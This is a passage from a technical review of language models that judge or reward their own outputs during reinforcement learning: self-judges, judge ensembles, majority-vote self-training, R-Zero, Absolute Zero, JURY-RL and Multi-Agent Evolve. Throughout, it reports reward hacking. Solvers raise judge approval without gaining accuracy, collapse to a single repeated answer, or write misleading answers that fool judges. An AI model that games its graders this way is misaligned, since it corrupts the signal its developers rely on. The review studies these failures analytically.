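Zhou explains the failure with a simple model in which all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, and a more plausible answer is never less likely to win any judge's approval. An ensemble combines their verdicts using a monotone rule, such as majority or unanimity, where an extra vote in favour can never turn acceptance into rejection. As plausibility rises, the ensemble becomes more likely to accept, and an answer plausible enough to satisfy every judge passes under any monotone rule that accepts unanimous approval.

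For unanimity, let q_i(s) be the chance that judge i accepts a wrong answer of plausibility s. If the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent, then

```
FPR of the ensemble = E_s[ q_1(s) · q_2(s) · q_3(s) ]
                    ≥ FPR_1 · FPR_2 · FPR_3
```

where E_s averages over the wrong answers. The ensemble therefore does no better than a panel with fully independent errors, and usually does worse. The result depends on the assumption that plausibility drives all the verdicts. A judge that worked out the answer and compared it would not fit the model.

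When Zhou rewarded the solver only for answers that all three judges in the ensemble accepted, the share of wrong answers they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which had no role in the reward, also accepted more of the wrong answers, rising from 56% to 85%.

Judges also share errors when no solver has trained against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had labelled. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

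```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)
```

With a correlation of φ = 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes. On the main dataset, the majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%, and established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of this gap. The correlations between Zhou's three judges on wrong answers ranged from 0.29 to 0.38, so by the same formula they are worth between 1.7 and 1.9 independent votes.

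### Inflation without training, and with a second model

Selecting the answers that a judge rates highly can inflate its approval even if no model changes. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N candidates and the judge chooses among them. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and judge its own work. Hidden unit tests measured correctness.

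The gap between the judge's approval and the test results grew from 20 points with one candidate per problem to 59 points with 16, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The solver could reason at length here, so a large gap requires neither DPO nor suppressed reasoning. But accuracy was low, as it was in the exposed settings on GSM8K.

The wording of the judge's prompt also had a large effect. Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate for the 16-candidate selections was 11 points too low with a strict prompt and 72 points too high with a lenient one. Both prompts were used on the same programs, with the same test results.

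Zhou also repeated the full training loop with Gemma-3-12B as solver and judge. In three of five runs, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. The other two runs showed no inflation, so two iterations of self-judging can cause reward hacking but do not always do so.

In the three inflated runs, Gemma's outputs also grew longer, and the share cut off at the token limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. Qwen's accepted errors had become shorter, so the two models' wrong answers were probably accepted for different reasons. Some of Gemma's gain could come from length or style. But the gain did not depend on Gemma's own judging, because a Qwen3-4B judge also accepted many more of the wrong answers in the two inflated runs that Zhou checked.

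### Committing to an answer first

With the solver's answer already in view, Qwen3-4B as judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, even when told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure. Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing, and accept the solver's answer only if the two matched, cut the false-positive rate to 1.2% on the same sample of 128 questions.

The judge performed similarly whether or not it could see the solver's answer while working on the problem. On the full test set, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the solver's answer accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. Committing to its own answer before judging also helped Llama-3.1-8B, which then accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

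The reason is that a judge that demands a match can accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. It cannot do so more often than it makes mistakes at all, which gives Zhou's independence bound:

```
FPR ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy on the problems the solver got wrong)
```

The judge must reach its answer without being influenced by the solver's. As a judge, Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so its ceiling was about 7%. The measured rate was lower because the judge and the solver rarely made the same mistake. With the other prompt, the rate was 71.9%, far above this ceiling, which Zhou takes as evidence that seeing an answer makes the judge more likely to agree with it.

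Zhou then used the blind judge's verdicts as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. These better verdicts prevented the inflation, but the solver's accuracy stayed flat. The exact-match control gained only three points, which suggests that accuracy could not improve much in this setup.

Three Gemma runs with a blind judge also showed no inflation, with a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. The self-judged counterpart of one run had not inflated either, so only the other two test whether a blind judge prevents inflation. The blind judge was also Qwen3-4B, so Gemma was no longer judging itself.

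### Independence or extra reasoning

The drop from 71.9% to 1.2% may overstate the effect of committing first, because the two judges probably differed in how much they could reason. The appendix to Zhou's paper sets a limit of 256 tokens for a judge that scores a visible answer. That judge's prompt also lists the score before the explanation, so the judge may have chosen a score before working anything out. In the Gemma runs, the blind judge had its thinking mode on and a budget of 2,048 tokens.

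The appendix does not give the blind judge's settings for the main Qwen runs. But the same model was right on 21% of the problems as a solver and 93% as a judge, so the judge could almost certainly reason while the solver could not. The experiment therefore shows that solving the problem and matching the answers works, but it does not separate the effect of the judge's independence from that of its extra computation. The reward also came from a much more capable version of the solver, an advantage that self-judging does not normally have.

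The programming experiment is a fairer comparison, since both kinds of judge could reason at length. Committing first helped much less here, reducing the gap for Qwen3-8B from 38 points to 23 when the model chose among 16 programs. The task may explain part of the difference, because the judge had to decide whether a program agreed with its own solution, and two correct programs can look quite different.

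Extra reasoning alone does not make a judge safe to train against. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026) trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on open-ended tasks. Training against judges that scored answers without reasoning soon led to reward hacking. Training against judges that reasoned first produced answers that a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored highly. But the models had learned to write misleading answers, which also deceived GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training.

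### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Committing to an answer first helps only if the judge can solve the task. In Zhou's programming experiment, it widened the gap for Qwen3-1.7B from 59 points to 64 because most of the model's own solutions were wrong. Lin and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave judges their own answers as a reference. On MMLU Pro, this improved verdicts only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. They expect this threshold to vary between tasks.

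Larger models can fail in the same way. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to write Python functions and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge them. Each run produced 12 batches of eight candidates, and the two highest-scoring candidates were the starting point for the next batch. Half the score came from visible unit tests and half from the judge. Hidden tests showed which functions were correct.

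One task was to merge overlapping intervals. With an ordinary judging prompt, 90 of 96 candidates in one run and 93 in another failed the hidden tests but got high scores from Opus. Opus quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks. When Opus had to commit to its own solution before judging, the number of such candidates fell to zero in both runs.

On another task, parsing text that describes a duration, committing first raised the number of such failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Opus's own solution accepted badly formed input, and functions with the same fault matched it. By the end of one run, the candidates passed exactly the same share of hidden tests as the judge's solution, though their scores were close to perfect.

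Gozel proposes checking beforehand whether the judge can solve the task. In three attempts each, neither Opus nor the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the duration task, where committing first had backfired. Haiku solved the interval task every time, but Opus solved it only once. Opus's success on that task after committing may have depended on luck, since it could have produced a faulty solution to compare against.

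The study covered four small tasks, and its author is founding a company that assesses automated judges. The study's check also needs hidden tests, so it can't show whether the judge is good enough on a task without a verifier or known answers.

The other condition is that a program can check whether the two answers match. This is easy for GSM8K, where each answer is a single integer. Where several answers are acceptable, a judge that has settled on one may reject the others. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found a related effect in judges that had no source to check against. Such a judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. The study attributes the increase to the judge forming its own answer to the question and using it as the reference. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future research.

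### Self-checking before any training

Zhou measured judges while a solver was learning to satisfy them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured judges with solvers that were not learning to do so, using 37 models and nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. The judges could use up to 8,192 tokens to reason before giving a verdict. For each solver–judge pair, the researchers calculated the generation–verification gap under rejection sampling.

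Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a judge in another family. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. These findings support using judges from other families, but Zhou's don't support any judge that only scores an answer it can see. Both can be true because a judge that makes different mistakes at first can still be misled once a solver has trained. In Zhou's experiment, Llama and Gemma were slightly worse than the self-judge at telling right answers from wrong ones even before training, though with little room to reason.

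*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) also reports weak self-checking, in this case on code. It tested whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro could distinguish its own correct programs from its own faulty programs that had passed incomplete tests. The model ranked the correct program higher 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It did so 89% of the time with programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though those errors may have been easier to spot.

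Lu and colleagues found that reasoning training made Qwen models better solvers but increased the share of their own wrong answers that they accepted as correct. One likely reason is that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check then has fewer errors left to catch, and the model has already missed them once.

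This also limits how much committing first can help a solver that already reasons as well as its judge. If both are right 30% of the time, the judge can accept up to 70% of wrong answers under the independence bound. The actual rate depends on how often the model repeats a mistake, because the judge is only checking whether two of the model's own answers agree.

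## Rewarding agreement in place of a judge's verdict

When a self-judge answers the question before grading the solver's answer, it rewards agreement between the two answers. Majority voting compares all the solver's samples with each other and needs no judge. Only the final answer counts, so persuasive reasoning and tidy formatting can't raise this reward, but the solver can raise it simply by giving the same answer more often.

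The vote picks one answer per question, so a single wrong pick can misjudge many samples at once. If a model gives the right answer in 40% of its samples and its most common wrong answer in 30%, a vote over enough samples rewards every right sample and nothing else. If the two shares are reversed, the vote rewards the wrong answer and rejects every right sample, and training makes the right answer rarer still. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the whole spread of answers and penalises overconfident ones instead of relying on the vote. In slides on the method, Yu reports a large gap between pass@64 and the majority vote, which means that the right answer often appears among the samples but loses the vote.

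### Early gains, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested the vote on human-written mathematics problems without using the recorded answers. They call the method self-rewarded training, or SRT. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three problem sets, with 32 samples per problem, and measured its accuracy on separate competition problems.

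On two of the sets, 12,000 problems from MATH and 919 from the AIME competition, SRT matched the peak accuracy of training on the true answers. On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The peak was about three-quarters of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached. On all three sets, the best SRT model was about twice as accurate as the original model.

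When accuracy collapsed, the vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The solver had begun to write nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward because a solver that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data, so the match with labelled training there depended on when training stopped.

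Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set, for which 1% of DAPO was enough. The second was to label the problems once, using the original model's votes, and keep those labels fixed. This kept training stable and worked about as well as SRT at its best. The last was to train only on the one-third of DAPO where the samples agreed most, which delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to that of labelled training on the full set. This selection needs no answer key, but it leaves out the problems on which the model is least consistent.

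### R-Zero: problems that split the solver

SRT still needs people to write the questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have the model write them. Two copies of one model act as proposer and solver, and training alternates between them. To score a question, the frozen solver answers it ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

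```
r = max(0, 1 − 2·|p − 1/2| − penalty)
```

where the penalty is the share of the batch that similarly worded questions take up. Before the penalty, a question earns 1 if five of the ten answers match, 0.6 if three or seven do, and 0 if all ten do. The reasoning behind the formula is that a yes-or-no reward varies most when p is one half, and Huang and colleagues cite theory that links this variance to how much the solver can learn.

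The paper calls p the solver's accuracy, but p measures only agreement among the solver's samples. The samples may disagree because the question is hard, or because it is ambiguous or has no answer, and the proposer earns the same reward either way.

After five training steps, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and the majority answer becomes the label. A task filter keeps the questions on which three to seven answers match the label. The upper limit removes easy questions, and the lower limit removes those with the least reliable labels. GRPO then trains the solver on the labels for 15 steps, which completes one iteration. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 26.3% on three general reasoning benchmarks before any training, 26.7% after training without the filter, and 31.2% after training with it.

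The table shows the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks. OctoThinker models derive from Llama 3.1.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero with an untrained proposer | Full R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6% | 45.0% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6% | 52.1% | 53.7% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6% | 27.5% | 29.3% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

Every model improved, but about two-thirds of Qwen3-8B's gain came without training the proposer. When Huang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on human-labelled problems instead, it averaged 50.5%, less than a point above R-Zero's average.

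Meanwhile, the labels got worse. Huang and colleagues checked them against GPT-4o's answers and, in a separate analysis, Gemini's. The scores in the last row come from the Gemini analysis and differ slightly from those above.

| Qwen3-4B-Base | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels correct, according to GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | not reported |
| Labels correct, according to Gemini | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |
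| Average mathematics score | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |

Both checkers can make mistakes, but they show the same decline. The main reason is probably that the questions became harder. The solver from the first iteration agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of the first set of questions and 47% of the third. Voting still helped, since 63% of the third set's labels were right and no solver's single answers were right more than 50.5% of the time.

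The model improved through the third iteration even though a third to a half of its labels were wrong, then got worse. Label errors alone don't explain the decline, because a 0.6-billion-parameter model started to deteriorate when 71% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also makes a model's output less diverse or amplifies its biases. Using separate copies of the model for the two roles helped. When one copy served both, its score peaked in the first iteration, and by the third only 33% of the labels were right. A successor, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), shows the proposer a few human-written examples to keep its questions grounded.

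R-Zero's standard prompt restricts problems to competition mathematics, and removing that restriction slightly improved the 8-billion-parameter model's scores outside mathematics. Huang and colleagues say the method can't yet be used for creative writing or dialogue.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scheme that starts from one prompt naming a topic. A single model with 3 billion parameters acts as both proposer and solver, and the proposer gets a reward of 1 unless the solver's answers all agree or all differ. Accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. For programming, the proposer writes five unit tests, and the solver's reward is the fraction of tests its program passes. This raised accuracy on Codeforces problems from 32% to 39%, although the tests come from the same model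 and may be wrong.

### Absolute Zero: labels from running code

Another way to label self-made problems is to run them. In the system that Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built, the proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the Python interpreter computes the output. The proposer can therefore set a problem that it couldn't solve itself. Each program, input and output can yield three kinds of task:

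- The solver predicts the output from the program and the input.
- The solver finds an input that produces a given output, and any input that works counts.
- The solver writes a program from a description and some example inputs and outputs, and the interpreter tests it on further examples that the solver hasn't seen.

A program enters training only if it runs without errors, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output when run twice. This filter checks that the problem has a definite answer, whereas R-Zero filters problems by whether the solver's answers agree.

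The same model is both proposer and solver. If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the proposer gets a reward of 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1. A task solved once in eight attempts gives the proposer 0.875, and one solved half the time gives it 0.5. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver can solve, but only rarely. Rewarding such hard tasks is safe here because the interpreter's answer is correct however rarely the solver finds it. R-Zero couldn't safely do the same, because the questions with the least agreement also have the least reliable labels.

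Training began from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on code benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, although it trained only on code. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, from 28.5% to 31.6% on code and from 3.4% to 6.8% on mathematics. Among the Qwen coder models, which ranged from 3 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones gained more.

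### What the task filter contributes

Absolute Zero gives truth-based rewards to both roles and filters the tasks as well. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated these parts, using Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles. The task was to predict the output of a Python program. They varied three things:

- **The solver's reward.** It was either 1 for matching the interpreter's output ("truth") or the share of the 16 samples that gave the same answer ("agreement").
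- **The proposer's reward.** It was 1 minus the solver's success rate, which they measured against either the interpreter's output ("truth") or the output that the proposer had predicted ("own claim").
- **The task filter.** When on, it admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. When off, it admitted anything in a readable format.

A repeat of the experiment used a small artificial language that was new to the model. The language has 15 operators, and every valid expression has exactly one whole number as its value, so a program's output can't be ambiguous. The table shows the share of test problems solved after training.

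| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Truth | Truth | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Truth | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Truth | Truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Truth | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

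Every Python run learned when the filter was on. Even when neither reward used the interpreter's output, accuracy was within four points of the run where both rewards used it. Without the filter, accuracy fell to nearly zero in every Python run, including those that rewarded the solver only for the true output.

The unfiltered runs failed in two ways. Under the agreement reward, the 16 samples converged on one answer regardless of the program. Within about 200 steps, agreement was almost complete and almost none of the answers were right. The solver could then no longer improve, because every sample in a group earned the same reward. Under the truth reward, the training pool filled with programs whose output depends on details such as random hash values or how Python displays decimals. The recorded output of such a program is partly arbitrary, so matching it teaches the solver little.

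Results from the artificial language support this account. Ambiguous programs can't exist there, and without the filter, solvers with a truth reward stayed near the starting level while those with an agreement reward still declined. However, filtered training produced only a small gain, from 0.53 to between 0.60 and 0.63. Each score is based on 150 problems and has a margin of error of about eight points, so this is only weak evidence of learning.

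Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability whatever the reward. This held in their runs of up to 700 steps, but the SRT results count against it as a general rule, because training on agreement collapsed on DAPO even though its problems are human-written and have definite answers. The filter also needs an interpreter, and R-Zero has no equivalent for problems in ordinary language, where its own filter can't distinguish a hard question from an ambiguous one.

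#### A proposer with access to the truth

In the unfiltered Python runs with an agreement reward, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox. They attribute it to this proposer writing clean, well-structured programs, on which the samples agree most easily. The solver can then maximise its reward sooner without becoming more accurate.

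The evidence for this explanation is weak. Both runs ended near zero and differed only in how fast they got there. On the artificial language, the run with the truth-based proposer ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. The filtered runs also trained on clean programs under an agreement reward, and they didn't collapse. The comparison does show that a truth-based reward for the proposer can't make up for a solver's reward that doesn't depend on the truth.

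#### A leaking filter

Pu and colleagues then let a fraction of the invalid programs through, with neither reward based on the truth. A 5% leak barely changed test accuracy, from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but it fell to 0.004 at 40%. An average that included other coding tasks was still slightly above its starting level at 40%, so it did not show this collapse.

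Another run kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through. By step 500, accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.69 under a strict filter. A 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm, so some of this difference may be chance variation between runs.

A strict filter reduces coverage. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and progress stopped once the solver had exhausted the older ones. Leaking didn't help because the main problem was a lack of new tasks of suitable difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

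### JURY-RL: a vote followed by a proof

In *JURY-RL*, Chen and colleagues use the majority vote only to choose which answer to check. The solver answers each problem eight times. An automatic pipeline translates the problem and the most common answer into the formal language Lean, then searches for a proof. If it finds one, the responses with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. Checking only one answer per problem keeps the amount of computation manageable.

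A failed search doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because the translation or the search may be at fault. Giving all eight samples zero would be safe, but GRPO would learn nothing from the problem. JURY-RL therefore uses a fallback reward called ResZero. Let α be the share of samples that gave the most common answer. For each of the remaining samples, let z_i be the share of the other remaining samples that gave the same answer as sample i, and let z̄ be the average of these values. Then

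```
r_i = α·(z_i − z̄) + c·α²     if sample i gave another answer
r_i = −c·α + c·α²            if sample i gave the most common answer
```

with c = 0.01. These rewards always add up to zero. Suppose the eight answers are A, A, A, A, B, B, C and D, and the search for a proof of A fails. Each B receives about +0.086, C and D about −0.081 each, and each A about −0.003. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are about +1.5 for B, −1.4 for C and D, and almost zero for A. In this case the fallback hardly penalises the majority answer. It mainly promotes the runner-up, which may also be wrong.

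The models trained on 7,500 problems from MATH. The table shows averages over nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code, instruction-following and general knowledge.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| True answers | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |
| JURY-RL | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Proof check, zero if it fails | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
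| Language-model judge | 34.0% | 30.9% | 41.6% |
| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Proof check, majority vote if it fails | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |

JURY-RL did as well as training on true answers and better than the other label-free rewards. The last two rows are a reason for caution about the smaller differences. Rewarding the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds is the same as plain majority voting, yet the two runs differ by seven points on Qwen2.5-7B. Either training on votes varies a lot between runs, or these runs differed in some other way.

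JURY-RL also scored 1.6 to 4.1 points higher on pass@k in mathematics than training on true answers. A likely reason is that the fallback keeps the solver from dropping less common answers, while under plain voting the solver soon gave only one answer to most problems.

The proof check is stricter than a language-model judge but still makes mistakes. On the training set, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for the judge. It also rejected more right answers, 12% compared with 4%. *Checking the Checkers* points out that Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and a faulty translation may state a different problem. The method covers only problems that the pipeline can translate and prove.

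### Gains from uninformative rewards

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, which can improve in mathematics even when the reward carries no information. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little from random rewards. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so its improvement doesn't by itself show that it learned anything from the votes.

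Random rewards can't favour right answers on average, since every sample has the same expected advantage of zero. The improvement must come from something else in the training or from what the model had already learned. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5-Math also improves when the reward checks only the format or favours wrong answers. As one possible explanation, it proposes that such training leads the model to retrieve memorised answers to benchmark problems.

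Another candidate is clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can usefully change in one update. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. The limit therefore holds back unlikely tokens more, which can make a model's output more uniform even if the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the output is and doesn't extract useful information from the rewards.

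*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the effect depends on the model's earlier training. The study trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, which the answers and rewards can't explain. Training on random tokens that gave no hint of a task produced little improvement.

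A study of unlabelled training therefore needs two control runs on the same model and problems, one with random rewards and one that rewards only the format. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues ran the format-only control. It raised accuracy on linear equations from 44% to 55%, about 70% of the gain from voting. On multiplication it produced only about a fifth of the gain, so most of the improvement there came from the vote. R-Zero includes a comparison with an untrained proposer but neither of these controls.

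Testing another model family also helps, provided the study trains that family on true answers too. In mathematics, R-Zero, Absolute Zero and JURY-RL all improved Llama-based models less than Qwen models, although R-Zero's largest gain in general reasoning was on the Llama-based OctoThinker-8B, from 11.7% to 23.0%. A smaller gain on Llama doesn't show that the larger gain on Qwen was spurious. In the JURY-RL experiments, even training on true answers raised the Llama model's average by only 3.5 points, compared with 14.4 for Qwen2.5-7B.

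The remaining explanation, memorisation, can't account for gains on problems that the model had no chance to memorise. The multiplication problems qualify because a program generated them for the test, and so does Pu and colleagues' artificial language, where the gains were small. On Python, scores in their filtered runs rose from 14% to about 70%, whether or not the reward used the true outputs. A run that rewarded only the format would show how much of that rise came from learning how to present an answer.

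## Multi-Agent Evolve, where one model proposes, solves and judges

Voting needs answers that a program can compare, and Absolute Zero needs tasks that a program can run. Self-play on ordinary questions and instructions needs another source of reward, usually a judge. In the first system below, most of the judging comes from outside the model. In the second, one small model writes the questions, answers them and grades the answers.

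### Language Self-Play

At Meta, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, made one model compete with itself at following instructions. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters. A special prompt puts the model in the proposer's role, and without that prompt it acts as the solver. In each iteration the proposer writes a batch of instructions, the solver answers each one several times, and a separate reward model gives every answer a score R. If V(q) is the average score of the answers to instruction q, and V̄ is the average over the whole batch, then

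```
advantage of an answer a to q   = R(q, a) − V(q)
advantage of the instruction q  = V̄ − V(q)
```

The proposer is trained to lower the same score that the solver is trained to raise, so the game is zero-sum and the proposer is rewarded for instructions that the solver answers badly. A KL penalty is meant to stop the proposer from lowering the score with meaningless strings.

Nothing else in the game requires an instruction to be worth answering. After 1,000 iterations, one sample instruction called for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, another called for a new programming language, with a compiler, in under 1,000 characters. Both times, the solver wrote that the task might be impossible, then answered anyway. In some runs the game degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". In their example, the fault was the solver's.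 It began answering most instructions in Python, whether or not that helped, because an early reward model gave such answers higher scores.

They therefore added a quality score. A frozen copy of the original model checks each instruction and answer against seven yes-or-no criteria. Two concern the clarity of the instruction, and the other five concern the answer's completeness, organisation and style. The score counts towards both roles' rewards, so both gain from a sensible exchange and the game is no longer zero-sum. With this change, training could continue without degenerating. But none of the seven criteria covers factual accuracy, so the score does not directly penalise errors such as the submarine answer's claim that the pressure at 100 metres is about 1,000 times that at sea level. The real figure is about 11 times.

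The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each trained model's AlpacaEval answers to the original model's. The comparison model was trained with GRPO on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions.

| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting from the GRPO model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on Alpaca | 40.9% | – |
| Self-play, zero-sum | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

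Kuba and colleagues count ties separately and assume the original model would win one third of comparisons against itself. By that standard, self-play did about as well as training on existing instructions, and added about two points when it followed that training. The win rates alone don't show how many of the other comparisons were ties rather than losses, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

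In the second stage, the win rate on Vicuna, a set of open-ended conversational instructions, rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, but results on Koala, a set of typical chatbot queries, got worse. Kuba and colleagues think the proposer's orderly, structured instructions caused the decline. A later version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, for the ICLR 2026 conference, adds mathematics and coding benchmarks, and its abstract drops the earlier claim that self-play was more effective than training on data.

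Only the instructions were "data-free", since the main reward came from an outside model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that this model's family was trained on 26 million preference pairs, curated with a mixture of human supervision and language-model judges. Kuba and colleagues had first used a reward model from OpenAssistant, and they discovered only through an outside evaluation, AlpacaEval, that its scores were rising without any improvement on that benchmark. They expect the reward model's judgement to limit how far the solver can improve. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) share this concern in *J-Zero* about any judge that stays fixed.

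### One round of Multi-Agent Evolve

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, removed the outside reward model. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct acts as proposer, solver and judge, and all three roles share one set of parameters. A round of training has seven steps:

1. The proposer writes a question, either from scratch or by altering one from a pool.
2. The judge scores the question's quality.
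3. The solver answers it five times, and the judge scores each answer. The average shows how hard the question is.
4. A task filter adds the question to the pool if its quality score is at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. The solver draws a question from the pool and answers it, and the judge scores the answer.
6. The judge draws a stored question and answer and writes an evaluation of them.
7. One update changes the shared parameters, using the rewards from all three roles.

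The judge scores questions and answers from 1 to 10 using written rubrics. An answer with any factual, arithmetic or logical error must score between 1 and 3. A correct but incomplete answer scores 4 to 7, and only a fully correct, concise one can score 8 or more. This rubric is stricter about accuracy than the one in Self-Rewarding Language Models, which awarded none of its points for accuracy. Questions that are unsolvable, contradictory or too open-ended fall in the lowest band, and ambiguous ones fall in the middle band.

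The judge writes an analysis before scoring, but it has no reference answer. Its prompt doesn't require it to solve the question before looking at the solver's answer. Solving first nearly eliminated false positives when Zhou tested it on GSM8K.

The rewards are

```
proposer:  (quality + (1 − average answer score) + format) / 3
solver:    (answer score + format) / 2
judge:     format
```

The format reward is 1 if the output contains exactly one question, answer or score inside the required tags, 0.5 if it contains more than one, and 0 if it contains none. It exists because the loop depends on a program that extracts these items. If the program can't find a score, training uses a neutral value instead.

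The algorithm, Task-Relative REINFORCE++, works like GRPO but normalises each reward against all the rewards for the same role, so it compares answers to different questions with each other. Chen, Wang and colleagues also left out the KL penalty.

### A question worked through the formulas

Suppose the proposer writes: "A train leaves at 14:40, arrives at 17:05 and stops for 12 minutes on the way. For how many minutes is it moving?" The answer is 133. The judge gives the question 8 out of 10, which becomes 0.8 if scores are converted by dividing by ten. The solver answers five times. Three answers are right and score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The other two are 145, which leaves out the stop, and score 0.2 each. The average is 0.6, so the difficulty term is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Correct formatting scores 1, so the proposer earns (0.8 + 0.4 + 1) / 3, or about 0.73.

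If the solver later draws this question from the pool and answers 133, a judge score of 0.9 gives it a reward of 0.95. If it answers 145 and the judge detects the mistake, the reward is 0.60. Correct formatting adds 0.5 to both rewards, so it doesn't affect which answer training favours.

If the judge overlooks the mistake and gives 145 a score of 0.9, the solver earns 0.95 for the wrong answer, the same as for the right one. If the judge also overlooks the two wrong answers among the first five, the average score for those five rises to 0.88 and the proposer's reward falls to 0.64. A lenient judge therefore pushes the solver towards mistakes that the judge misses, but it also discourages the proposer from asking questions on which the judge approves every answer. This might slow the growth of false positives. However, the proposer also gains when the judge wrongly rejects correct answers,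 because this makes a question look harder than it is.

The table compares this question with three others, all correctly formatted.

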